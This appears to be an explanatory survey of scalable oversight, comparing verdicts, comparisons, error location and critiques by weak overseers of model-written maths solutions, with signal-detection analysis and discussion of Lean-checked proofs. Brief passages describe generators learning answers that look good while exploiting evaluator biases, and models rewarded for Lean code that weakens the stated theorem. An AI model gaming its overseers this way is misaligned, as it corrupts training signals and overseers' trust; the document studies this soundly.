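# Verifying, comparing, locating errors and critiquing: what weak overseers can judge in reasoning tasks, and how to train on it

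## The four questions an overseer can be asked about a solution

Developers train large language models partly on judgments of their work. A model attempts a task, a person or another model judges the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of attempt that was approved. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from bad. Once the model is more capable than its judge, the judge can miss mistakes, and training then rewards them. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to use hundreds of pages of records to work out which laws a company has broken. Few people could grade that answer without redoing much of the work.

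The *overseer* is the human or model that supervises another model by judging solutions, and the *generator* is the model that writes those solutions. An overseer is *weak* when it is less able at the task than the generator, so even a professor of mathematics is a weak overseer of a model that is better at mathematics than she is.

### One solution, four judgments

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show the screen on which their human labellers graded solutions, and the problem on it is ordinary school algebra. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? Suppose a generator returns the following, solution A:

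1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. Multiplying out the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7, and the numerator is 7.

Line 5 is wrong. The 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the right-hand side should be 6x − 14, which makes the numerator 14. The algebra in line 6 is correct, but it starts from the false equation in line 5.

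Suppose the generator also writes a solution B by another route. Since the fraction equals 2/5, call the numerator 2k and the denominator 5k. Then 5k = 3(2k) − 7 = 6k − 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14. Solution B is correct.

| Question | What the overseer sees | What it returns | Right reply here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the solution correct? | The problem and A | A *verdict*: correct or incorrect | Incorrect |
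| Which of two solutions is better? | The problem, A and B | A *comparison*: A or B | B |
| Which step fails first? | The problem and A, in numbered steps | An *error location*: a step number, or "no error" | 5 |
| What is wrong with it? | The problem and A | A *critique*: a written statement of the flaw | "The 2 must also multiply the 7, so line 5 should read 5x = 6x − 14." |

To *verify* a solution is to give a verdict on it, and an overseer can reach a verdict on A in several ways. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, though a weak overseer often can't. It can put 7 back into the problem, get 7/14, see that this is a half, and stop. This check takes little skill, but many problems don't allow it. Or it can read the solution line by line, in which case it can reject A after finding one bad line but must check all six before accepting it.

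To compare A and B, the overseer can grade each separately and pick the better one, or find where they disagree and judge only that point. Here the final answers differ, so the overseer can decide by substituting both into the original problem, without reading either solution. An overseer that does read them could be misled, because they contain equations of the same form. The equation 5x = 6x − 7 is false in A, where x is the numerator, but 5k = 6k − 7 is true in B, where k is a different quantity. A comparison is also only relative, so the overseer would have had to pick a winner even if both solutions were wrong.

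Locating an error requires the overseer to check, in order, whether each line follows from the problem and the lines above it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) represents the answer for a solution of T steps as a number j from 1 to T + 1, where j = T + 1 means that there is no error. Solution A has six steps, so there are seven possible answers, compared with two for a verdict. The overseer looks for the *first* wrong step because, as the same paper notes, the correctness of later steps can become ambiguous. For example, line 6 follows from line 5 but is false of the fraction.

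The overseer also needs a rule for what counts as wrong. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. A true but pointless step does not count as a mistake under that rule. Lightman and colleagues gave labellers a third label, neutral, for steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea.

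Lightman and colleagues argue that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. This seems right for an overseer that can only read the solution. If it couldn't check the answer by putting 7 back into the problem, it would have no grounds for rejecting A until it reached line 5. But an overseer that can solve the problem itself could still reject A without knowing where the mistake is.

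Critiquing requires more than locating an error. The overseer must also understand why it is an error and explain it so that others can follow. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the ability to tell that an answer is flawed from the ability to state the flaw. For example, people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Stating the flaw gives others a claim they can check. A reader who skimmed past line 5 can multiply 2 by 7 and see that the critique is right. But a critic can write just as fluently about a correct line, so someone has to judge the critique too.

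### From judgments to training

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and is trained to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This requires far more attempts than people can grade. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people judge a sample of attempts and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on those judgments to score the rest. People supply the standard for good outcomes, and reinforcement learning has to find out how to meet it. The reward model is liable to miss whatever the overseer systematically misses. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write answers that look good to the evaluator but are flawed in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases.

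Each kind of judgment gives the reward model different training data. A verdict labels all of solution A "incorrect". A comparison yields a pair from which the reward model learns to score B above A. An error location yields a label for each line up to the mistake. A critique is text, so someone must turn it into a number before it can serve as a reward, for instance by rating how severe the flaw is. A generator can also use the critique to write a corrected solution.

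A reward model is useful even without retraining the generator. In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N solutions to the same problem and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. With solutions A and B (N = 2), a sound reward model selects the answer 14. Best-of-N cannot help when all N solutions are wrong. Researchers also use it to test reward models, because a more reliable one picks a correct solution more often.

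The remaining distinction is between *outcome supervision*, which trains on a judgment of the final answer or the whole solution, and *process supervision*, which trains on judgments of the individual steps. Under outcome supervision, solution A gets one bad mark, which covers its four sound lines as well as the line with the error. Under process supervision, the overseer approves lines 1 to 4 and marks line 5 as wrong. Uesato and colleagues label every line from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues leave the lines after that mistake unlabelled, partly to keep the cost of human labelling close to that of judging whole solutions.

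The main argument for outcome supervision is that it takes less human work. When a problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's answer without human review. Judging steps by hand requires annotators who understand the task. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argues that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision may reward bad reasoning that reaches a good result. Developers can also combine the two. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes reward models as a supplement to sparse outcome checks, adding partial credit or feedback on the process.

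### Answer keys and sound reasoning

An overseer who is told that the correct answer is 14 can judge solution A without doing any algebra. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) argues more generally that preparation can make checking easy, as an answer key does for a competition problem and a good set of test cases does for many programming problems. But someone has to do that preparation, and for a problem that no overseer can solve, there may be no answer key.

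Judging a solution without a reference answer is harder and more relevant. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the judging model receives only the problem and the solution and replies "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers then grade its replies against the true answer. Uesato and colleagues used an intermediate setup, in which annotators had a reference solution when marking the first mistake. This made their task easier than that of an overseer who has only the generator's work.

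An answer key can also miss errors in reasoning. Suppose solution C copies A through the false equation in line 5 and then continues, "So x = 7. The fraction has a 2 on top, so the numerator is 2 × 7 = 14." Line 1 defined x as the numerator, so nothing justifies the doubling, but 14 matches the key. Outcome supervision based on the key therefore rewards C exactly as much as B.

For this reason Uesato and colleagues count two kinds of error separately. The *final-answer error rate* is the share of problems on which the model fails to give the right answer. The *trace error rate* is the share of correctly answered problems on which the reasoning contains at least one wrong step. A program can easily filter out wrong answers, but solutions like C pass the filter, and a pupil who studied C would learn a method that fails on the next problem.

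The word "correct" is therefore ambiguous. Solution C is correct if only the final answer counts, but incorrect if the reasoning counts. Either way, the error is in line 5. Zhou and colleagues define a correct solution as one whose final answer matches the true one, so by their definition an overseer who rejects C for its bad algebra has made a mistake.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this assumes, as Leike and colleagues explicitly do, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". Evaluation can be easier because it takes less labour or fewer insights. If the assumption holds, people can train a model to do things they could not do themselves. Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) calls it a very general principle and extends it to AI alignment research. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes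 it as the working premise of best-of-N and of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Checking an answer is easier than producing one, usually because producing it involves a search and checking it does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce one, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the whole difference is the work the search takes. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is roughly the P versus NP question, which remains open. In open-ended work, the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, and choosing by it improves the average result without guaranteeing a correct one.

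Factoring is a clear example of a problem whose solutions are much easier to verify than to find. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number, the product of two secret primes, from a list that RSA Security published as a challenge. In September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number that divides it. The previous record, RSA-250, had reportedly taken months and tens of thousands of computers. Confirming Lu's result took a single division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* (2026) pointed out. Later that month Stephen Weis used the AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors, so anyone can check them by multiplying.

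The check requires almost no ability, so a weak overseer can do it no matter how much more able the solver is. The assumption that checking is easier than producing does not guarantee this, because checking can be easier than producing for the same person and still be too hard for an overseer much weaker than the generator. No one has proved that finding factors must be slow, but no published method makes it fast for large numbers on an ordinary computer. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported talk, without evidence, that an AI laboratory had found such a method.

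Other tasks give the overseer less of an advantage. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that a new diet anyone could propose in a sentence takes years to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving it. But factual questions may be less clear-cut, because people often recognise a name they could not recall, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) treats as another case of checking being easier than answering. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where there are almost no possible answers to search through. They expect the advantage to return once the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one.

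The assumption looks weakest for long-range policy questions. An overseer who cannot judge a plan for dealing with climate change might break it into smaller questions and get help with each. Saunders and colleagues doubt that this always works, because the plan may raise complex economic questions that may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. Suppose the plan is a carbon tax that rises over forty years. An overseer cannot check it by substituting an answer back into the problem, as with the 7 in solution A, and the results arrive decades too late to train on. Giving a verdict on the plan requires a forecast, and comparing it with a rival plan requires a second one. A critique can still catch an arithmetic error or an omitted cost, but even a plan that survives critique may rest on a forecast that no overseer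 could check.

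## How to compare the difficulty of different judgments

Raw accuracies cannot show which kind of judgment is hardest, because the tasks differ in how likely a guess is to be right and in how much evidence the overseer has to go on. Suppose an overseer gives the right verdict on 69% of solutions, picks the better of two solutions 76% of the time, and names the wrong step in 34% of flawed solutions. An overseer that is equally discerning in all three tasks could produce exactly these numbers, even though they make it look good at comparing and bad at locating errors.

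### What guessing scores

An overseer that guesses at random picks the better of two solutions half the time and gets half its verdicts right. A random guess at the location of an error is right much less often. For solution A, which has seven possible answers, it is right one time in seven. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding on model-written solutions. These average about five steps for grade-school problems and nearly nine for Olympiad problems, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time on the grade-school problems and 10% on the Olympiad problems. Favoring early steps would improve the guesses, because many of the errors come early.

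Chance accuracy on critiques is close to zero because a critique is free-form, and a random statement about a solution almost never describes its flaw. However, a lenient grader might accept a vague complaint, such as that the algebra needs more care.

With verdicts, an overseer can also score well by always guessing the more common answer. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, 207 of the 400 solutions to grade-school problems contain an error, as do 759 of the 1,000 solutions in the hardest part. An overseer that rejected every solution unread would be right on 52% of the first set and 76% of the second. It would appear better at judging harder problems only because the generators made errors in more of their solutions. Comparisons avoid this problem because every pair has one winner and one loser.

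The usual fix is to score correct and incorrect solutions separately. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct solutions the overseer accepts, and the *true-negative rate* is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two, which does not depend on the proportion of solutions that are correct.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two judges that searched 1,000 responses for safety violations, which about 8% of the responses contained. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) because nearly all the responses were harmless, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

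Balanced accuracy also determines how well a judge can tell two generators apart. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between them is the true difference multiplied by 2b − 1, where b is the judge's balanced accuracy. If one generator solves 60% of problems and another solves 40%, a judge with a balanced accuracy of 69% will measure a gap of about 8 points instead of 20.

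Tests of error-finding often report a harmonic mean instead: 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), where TPR and TNR are the two rates. Zheng and colleagues call this F1, although the ordinary F1 score is a different quantity. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, use the clearer name *balanced F1*. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an overseer cannot make up for missing every error by accepting every correct solution. Here is how three overseers that know nothing would score when giving verdicts on the hardest part of Zheng and colleagues' collection:

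| Overseer | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 24% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 76% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Balanced F1 therefore penalises one-sidedness as well as lack of discernment.

For error location, a flawed solution counts as a true negative only if the overseer identifies the step containing the error. On Pandit and colleagues' test, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in 1% of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy was 49% and its balanced F1 was 2.5%.

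Pandit and colleagues take 50% as the score for random guessing on both measures. This is right for verdicts but too high for balanced F1 on error location. Suppose the first error is equally likely to be at each of T steps, and a guesser answers "no error" with probability q and otherwise names a step at random. It will be right on a fraction q of correct solutions and (1 − q)/T of flawed ones, so its best possible balanced F1 is 2/(1 + √T)². With nine steps, that is 12.5%. Pandit and colleagues describe one process reward model with a score of 37% as below random guessing, but 37% is about three times the guesser's best score.

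### Putting the judgments on one scale

Psychologists who study how people detect faint sights and sounds use *signal-detection theory* to compare tasks like these. To apply it to overseers, we can treat an overseer's suspicion after reading a solution as a single number. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct solutions and another for flawed ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for correct solutions and d′ ("d-prime") for flawed ones. The distance between the two averages, d′, is the overseer's *sensitivity*.

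To give a verdict, the overseer rejects the solution if its suspicion exceeds a threshold. An unbiased overseer sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, at d′/2. Its verdict is then correct with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When d′ = 1, this probability is about 69%.

To compare a correct solution with a flawed one, the overseer picks whichever seems less suspicious. The difference in suspicion averages d′. Both suspicions vary, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the overseer is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). With d′ = 1, that is 76%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gives the same figure. The overseer is no more discerning than before, but it does better because it has a second solution to examine and knows that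 exactly one of the two is correct.

Now suppose a solution has m steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the overseer names the most suspicious step. It is right if the wrong step looks worse than all m − 1 sound ones. Das and Geisler (2021), in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, give a general formula for such tasks. When all the bell curves have the same width, it becomes

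P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx.

Here φ(x − d′) is the height of the wrong step's bell curve at suspicion x, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the chance that every sound step falls below x. With two steps, the formula gives the same result as for a comparison. With ten steps and d′ = 1, numerical integration gives 34%.

| Task | Guessing (d′ = 0) | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 50% | 69% | 84% |
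| Comparison | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong step among ten | 10% | 34% | 67% |

An overseer that scored 76% on both verdicts and comparisons would have a d′ of 1.4 for verdicts and 1 for comparisons, so it would be more discerning in its verdicts. Guessing gives a d′ of 0 however many answers a task offers, which is why *Measuring visual information gathering in individuals with ultra low vision* uses d′ for tests with different numbers of options.

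Only experiments can show whether an overseer has the same d′ in different tasks. Lesmes and colleagues measured the same people's sensitivity to faint visual patterns with both yes-or-no questions and forced choices, and the two sets of estimates agreed closely. That agreement may not carry over to reading proofs, which is a very different task. A wrong step may also stand out from sound steps more or less than a wrong solution stands out from correct ones.

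In practice the overseer must also be able to answer "no error", which makes locating errors considerably harder. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, a paper on recognition memory, describes a model that fits this task, in which the observer reports a target only if the strongest candidate exceeds a threshold. Suppose an overseer with d′ = 1 applies the unbiased threshold of 0.5 to each of ten steps. It accepts a sound step 69% of the time, so it accepts all ten steps of a correct solution only 2.5% of the time. To accept half the correct solutions, it must raise the threshold to about 1.5. It then locates the error in only 25% of flawed solutions, giving a balanced accuracy of 37% and a balanced F1 of 33%.

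### Readiness to say "wrong"

The position of the threshold is called the *criterion*. It reflects how readily the overseer says "wrong", which is separate from how well it can tell wrong from right. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate both for language models. Let H be the share of flawed solutions that the overseer rejects and FA the share of correct solutions that it rejects, known as false alarms. With z as the inverse of Φ,

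d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The value of c is 0 for an unbiased overseer, positive for one that is reluctant to reject, and negative for one that is quick to reject.

If the overseer with d′ = 1 raises its threshold by one standard deviation, it accepts 93% of correct solutions but catches only 31% of flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy drops from 69% to 62% and its balanced F1 from 69% to 46%, although its ability to tell correct solutions from flawed ones hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the 46% might look for a more capable overseer when changing the threshold would be enough.

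In language models, the criterion (c) and sensitivity (d′) separate fairly well but not perfectly. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by only 0.16. Attempts to bias the models changed d′ reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons, but in no consistent direction. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, both shifted the criterion and increased sensitivity.

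*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a shifting criterion. Five language models acted as quality-control reviewers on 19 tasks. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant to a user with several requirements, and the restaurant met either all of them or all but one. The models also saw a set of customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed any unmet requirement.

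The researchers then varied the *procedural trace*, the assistant's account of how it reached its recommendation. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, and with two longer traces. The detailed trace went through the requirements one by one, and the most elaborate one also added a claim that the assistant had rechecked a particular requirement, which in flawed recommendations was the one the restaurant failed to meet. The traces came from templates and added no evidence.

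One might expect a confident trace to lull an overseer into accepting bad work. Instead, the overseers rejected more good work. These are the pooled results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described:

| Trace | Accuracy | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
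| Detailed, with false check | 70% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The effect varied greatly between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Anthropic models. Part of the problem was that overseers could not tell which restaurant a review was about. With the most elaborate trace, labelling the reviews cut qwen3-next-80b's false alarms from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, false alarms still rose with more detailed traces in three of the five models.

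Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole drop in accuracy comes from a shift in the criterion towards rejection. The evidence for that shift is strong, but the evidence that sensitivity (d′) held steady is weaker. Overseers missed 1.4% of flawed recommendations when they saw no trace and none when they saw a detailed one. When an overseer catches every error, z(H) is infinite, so the researchers have to apply a statistical correction, which partly determines the estimate of d′. The pooled figures also hide differences between models. For qwen3-next-80b, the published false-alarm rates and criteria imply that d′ fell from about 2.2 to between 0.6 and 0.7. Errors subtle enough that overseers sometimes miss them would give a better test of sensitivity.

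Whether a stricter criterion is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chen and colleagues work this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Overseers who see no trace miss 7 flawed recommendations and raise 195 false alarms, while those who see a detailed trace miss none but raise 300 false alarms. The stricter overseers, who see the trace, are the better choice only if a miss does more than fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

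### Information and cost

A label is useful to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the right answer, and information theory measures this in bits. A perfectly reliable label for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries one bit. If the label is right with probability p, and errors are equally likely in both directions, it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. With d′ = 1, a verdict carries 0.11 bits and a comparison carries 0.21.

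For an overseer that reads everything in full, comparing two solutions has no advantage over judging each one separately. The comparison seems to provide twice as much information as a single verdict, but it requires reading two solutions, and two separate verdicts would together carry 0.22 bits.

Naming the one wrong step among ten carries about 0.31 bits at d′ = 1, if the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other steps. This judgment also has more room to improve, because a perfect choice among ten equally likely steps carries 3.3 bits, while a perfect verdict or comparison carries at most one. If half the solutions are correct and the overseer can also answer "no error", the maximum falls to about 2.7 bits.

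The time each label takes can matter more than any of this. Pandit and colleagues' annotators needed 90 minutes on average to grade a solution of about nine steps, and reviewing the grades took another 63. They marked every step, which takes longer than stopping at the first mistake. An overseer that can judge a solution only by reading it has to find a mistake before rejecting it, so reporting where the mistake is takes almost no extra time. With a shortcut, the overseer can reach a verdict without finding the mistake. For example, it can put 7 back into the original fraction and reject solution A in seconds, nearly certain of its verdict. Comparisons can also be quick if the overseer can go straight to the point where two solutions disagree.

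Verdicts are also an efficient way to measure the overseer. Lesmes and colleagues cite earlier work on perception in which yes-or-no questions gave estimates with a quarter to half the spread of forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. However, the experimenter also has to measure false alarms, or the overseer's criterion for saying yes will distort the result.

### Where the formulas break down

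The comparison formula treats the overseer's suspicions of the two solutions as independent, but two solutions from the same generator often share passages. Anything confusing in a shared passage affects both suspicions equally and cancels out. If the suspicions have a correlation of 0.5, an overseer with d′ = 1 picks the right solution 84% of the time instead of 76%. But if the overseer believes the same false rule as the generator, a flawed solution can look less suspicious than a correct one. With d′ = −1, the overseer would pick the right solution only 24% of the time, and asking it again would not help.

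The bell curves may also differ in width. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that in perception experiments, internal responses often vary more when a target is present. An overseer's responses to flawed solutions probably vary more too, since flaws range from obvious slips to gaps that an expert could miss. If so, a single d′ describes the overseer only roughly.

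Steps are not independent either. An overseer that tests the final answer of solution A will become suspicious of line 6, although the first mistake is in line 5. The formula for ten steps does not account for this dependence.

The answer format also affects accuracy. If an overseer could report exactly how strongly it suspects each solution of being wrong, separate scores would order a pair as well as a direct comparison does. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked two language models to judge descriptions of simulated moon landings. Scores from 0 to 10 ordered pairs correctly only 55% to 57% of the time, counting ties as half right, compared with 65% to 66% for direct comparisons. About half the pairs had tied scores, so the scores missed many differences that the models could detect.

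The comparison formula also requires one good solution and one bad one, but a weak generator often produces two bad ones. In Yu's experiments, the models' rankings were almost perfect when exactly one of the two landers had crashed. When both had crashed, the model that Yu used for training picked the better flight 78% of the time if the two differed clearly, and 53% of the time if they were nearly tied. Early in training, both landers had crashed in nearly all the pairs it judged.

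## Accepting or rejecting a whole solution

An overseer can decide whether to accept a solution by comparing its final answer to an answer key, solving the problem again, reading the solution line by line, or running a formal version of it through a proof checker. Each method produces different kinds of errors, so overseers with the same accuracy can put quite different mistakes into the training data.

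### Routes to a verdict

Models match final answers to a key almost perfectly. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the final answer from each solution to an olympiad problem and compare it with the key. This requires recognizing equivalent answers, such as "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)". On 800 solutions that people had also graded, the model accepted 517 of the 525 right answers and rejected 274 of the 275 wrong ones.

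Matching can't catch a solution like C, which reaches 14 by bad algebra. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such solutions are by having people read the reasoning behind models' correct answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on final answers. When the reasoning had to be valid too, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 almost 30%.

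An overseer without an answer key can solve the problem itself and check whether a solution reaches the same answer. If the overseer gets the problem wrong, it will reject correct solutions, and on multiple-choice questions it can do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the overseer always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution, so its true-positive rate is 0. It accepts about half of the flawed solutions, because each has picked one of the two wrong options, so its true-negative rate is about 50% and its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some of their models scored below 50% on hard verbal reasoning questions. With open-ended answers, an overseer that is wrong rarely gives the same answer as a flawed solution, so it rejects nearly everything and its balanced accuracy rises to about 50%.

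An overseer that reads line by line does not need to solve the problem, but it has to judge every line correctly. Some sound lines in a long solution will look doubtful, and an overseer that rejects a solution over any doubtful line will accept almost none. In practice, models mix approaches. When Zhou and colleagues asked their models to look for mistakes, the models tended to write their own solutions and compare them with the one they were given.

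### What a proof assistant leaves to the overseer

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The check works equally well however capable the proof's author is, so a weak overseer can use it to check a proof they could not have found, just as someone can check a proposed factor of a 260-digit number with a single division.

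An overseer who trusts the proof checker Lean can skip a proof's argument, but still has to check what was proved. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra needed a further 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it, and anyone can now run the check. OpenAI describes the result as statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. Those statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, and a fluid at rest needs one to start moving. Hales accordingly lists the result as "forced blowup". A reader who took the headline to mean that a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force would be accepting a claim that Lean did not check.

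The fraction problem shows how a formal statement can misrepresent the original problem. By default, Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers rounds down. The statement "7/(3 × 7 − 7) = 2/5" therefore becomes 0 = 0, and Lean will accept a proof that solution A's wrong answer satisfies the equation. The proof is valid, but the statement uses division that rounds down where the problem requires ordinary division.

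This risk is greater when a model writes the Lean code, because rewarding a model for code that compiles also rewards it for making the statement easier. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running several tests on AI-written code before relying on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had run those tests systematically. Still, the code is some evidence that a paper is correct. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers, none of which had Lean code.

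Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse: finding any formal proof of a correctly translated theorem, and faithfully translating a written text, including its argument. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written Navier–Stokes proof. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if the written proof is wrong. But the written proof, which people will read and learn from, remains unverified.

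Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the unsolvable halting problem. No procedure can therefore work for every mathematical text. A mathematician can still read one formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

Someone still has to read the formal theorem statements, as Popular AI pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) when OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean theorem is weaker than the one the company announced. Anthropic announced a disproof on the same day. According to its paper,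 AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, which was the one judgment that formal checking had left to people.

Lean's verdict also doesn't help an overseer understand the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, mentions that experts are still writing what he hopes will be a more comprehensible account of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to approximate certain problems. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) goes further, calling belief in a Lean-checked result that one has not studied "basically an appeal to authority". This matters little for training, because a reward needs only the verdict. The more serious limit is that most work outside mathematics and programming has no formal version to check.

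### Hard problems and strong generators

Without Lean or an answer key, the overseer has only the problem and the solution. Zhou and colleagues studied this case with 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fourteen open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o each wrote 64 solutions to every problem. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all the models, half of them correct where possible. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the share of all attempts that were correct.

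The models rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty. The researchers had another model read GPT-4o's explanations for rejecting correct solutions. On hard problems, 39% of the explanations contained a mistake GPT-4o had made while solving the problem itself, so re-solving accounts for many, but not most, of these false rejections.

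As generators got stronger, verifiers judged correct solutions slightly more accurately but wrong solutions much less accurately. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The problems were comparable because Zhou and colleagues counted only those that every generator had got wrong at least once.

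Wrong solutions from weak generators are easy to recognize because they contain contradictions or arithmetic slips, or stop without giving an answer. Stronger generators make these mistakes less often. When a stronger generator overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with the omission, so the reader doesn't notice anything wrong.

This is the central result for weak overseers. A developer can choose easier problems or adjust the overseer's threshold, but the purpose of scalable oversight is to supervise a strong generator, and training makes that generator stronger. An overseer's accuracy on today's solutions will therefore tend to overstate its accuracy on later ones. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 59%.

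The loss is easy to overlook because strong generators make fewer mistakes. Suppose an overseer accepts every correct solution. One generator solves 40% of problems, and the overseer rejects 68% of its wrong solutions, so 68% of the accepted solutions are correct. A stronger generator solves 80%, and the overseer rejects 17% of its wrong solutions, so 83% of the accepted solutions are correct. The overseer's checking raises the share of correct solutions by only 3 percentage points for the stronger generator, compared with 28 for the weaker one. The remaining mistakes are ones the overseer missed, so training on its verdicts would reward them.

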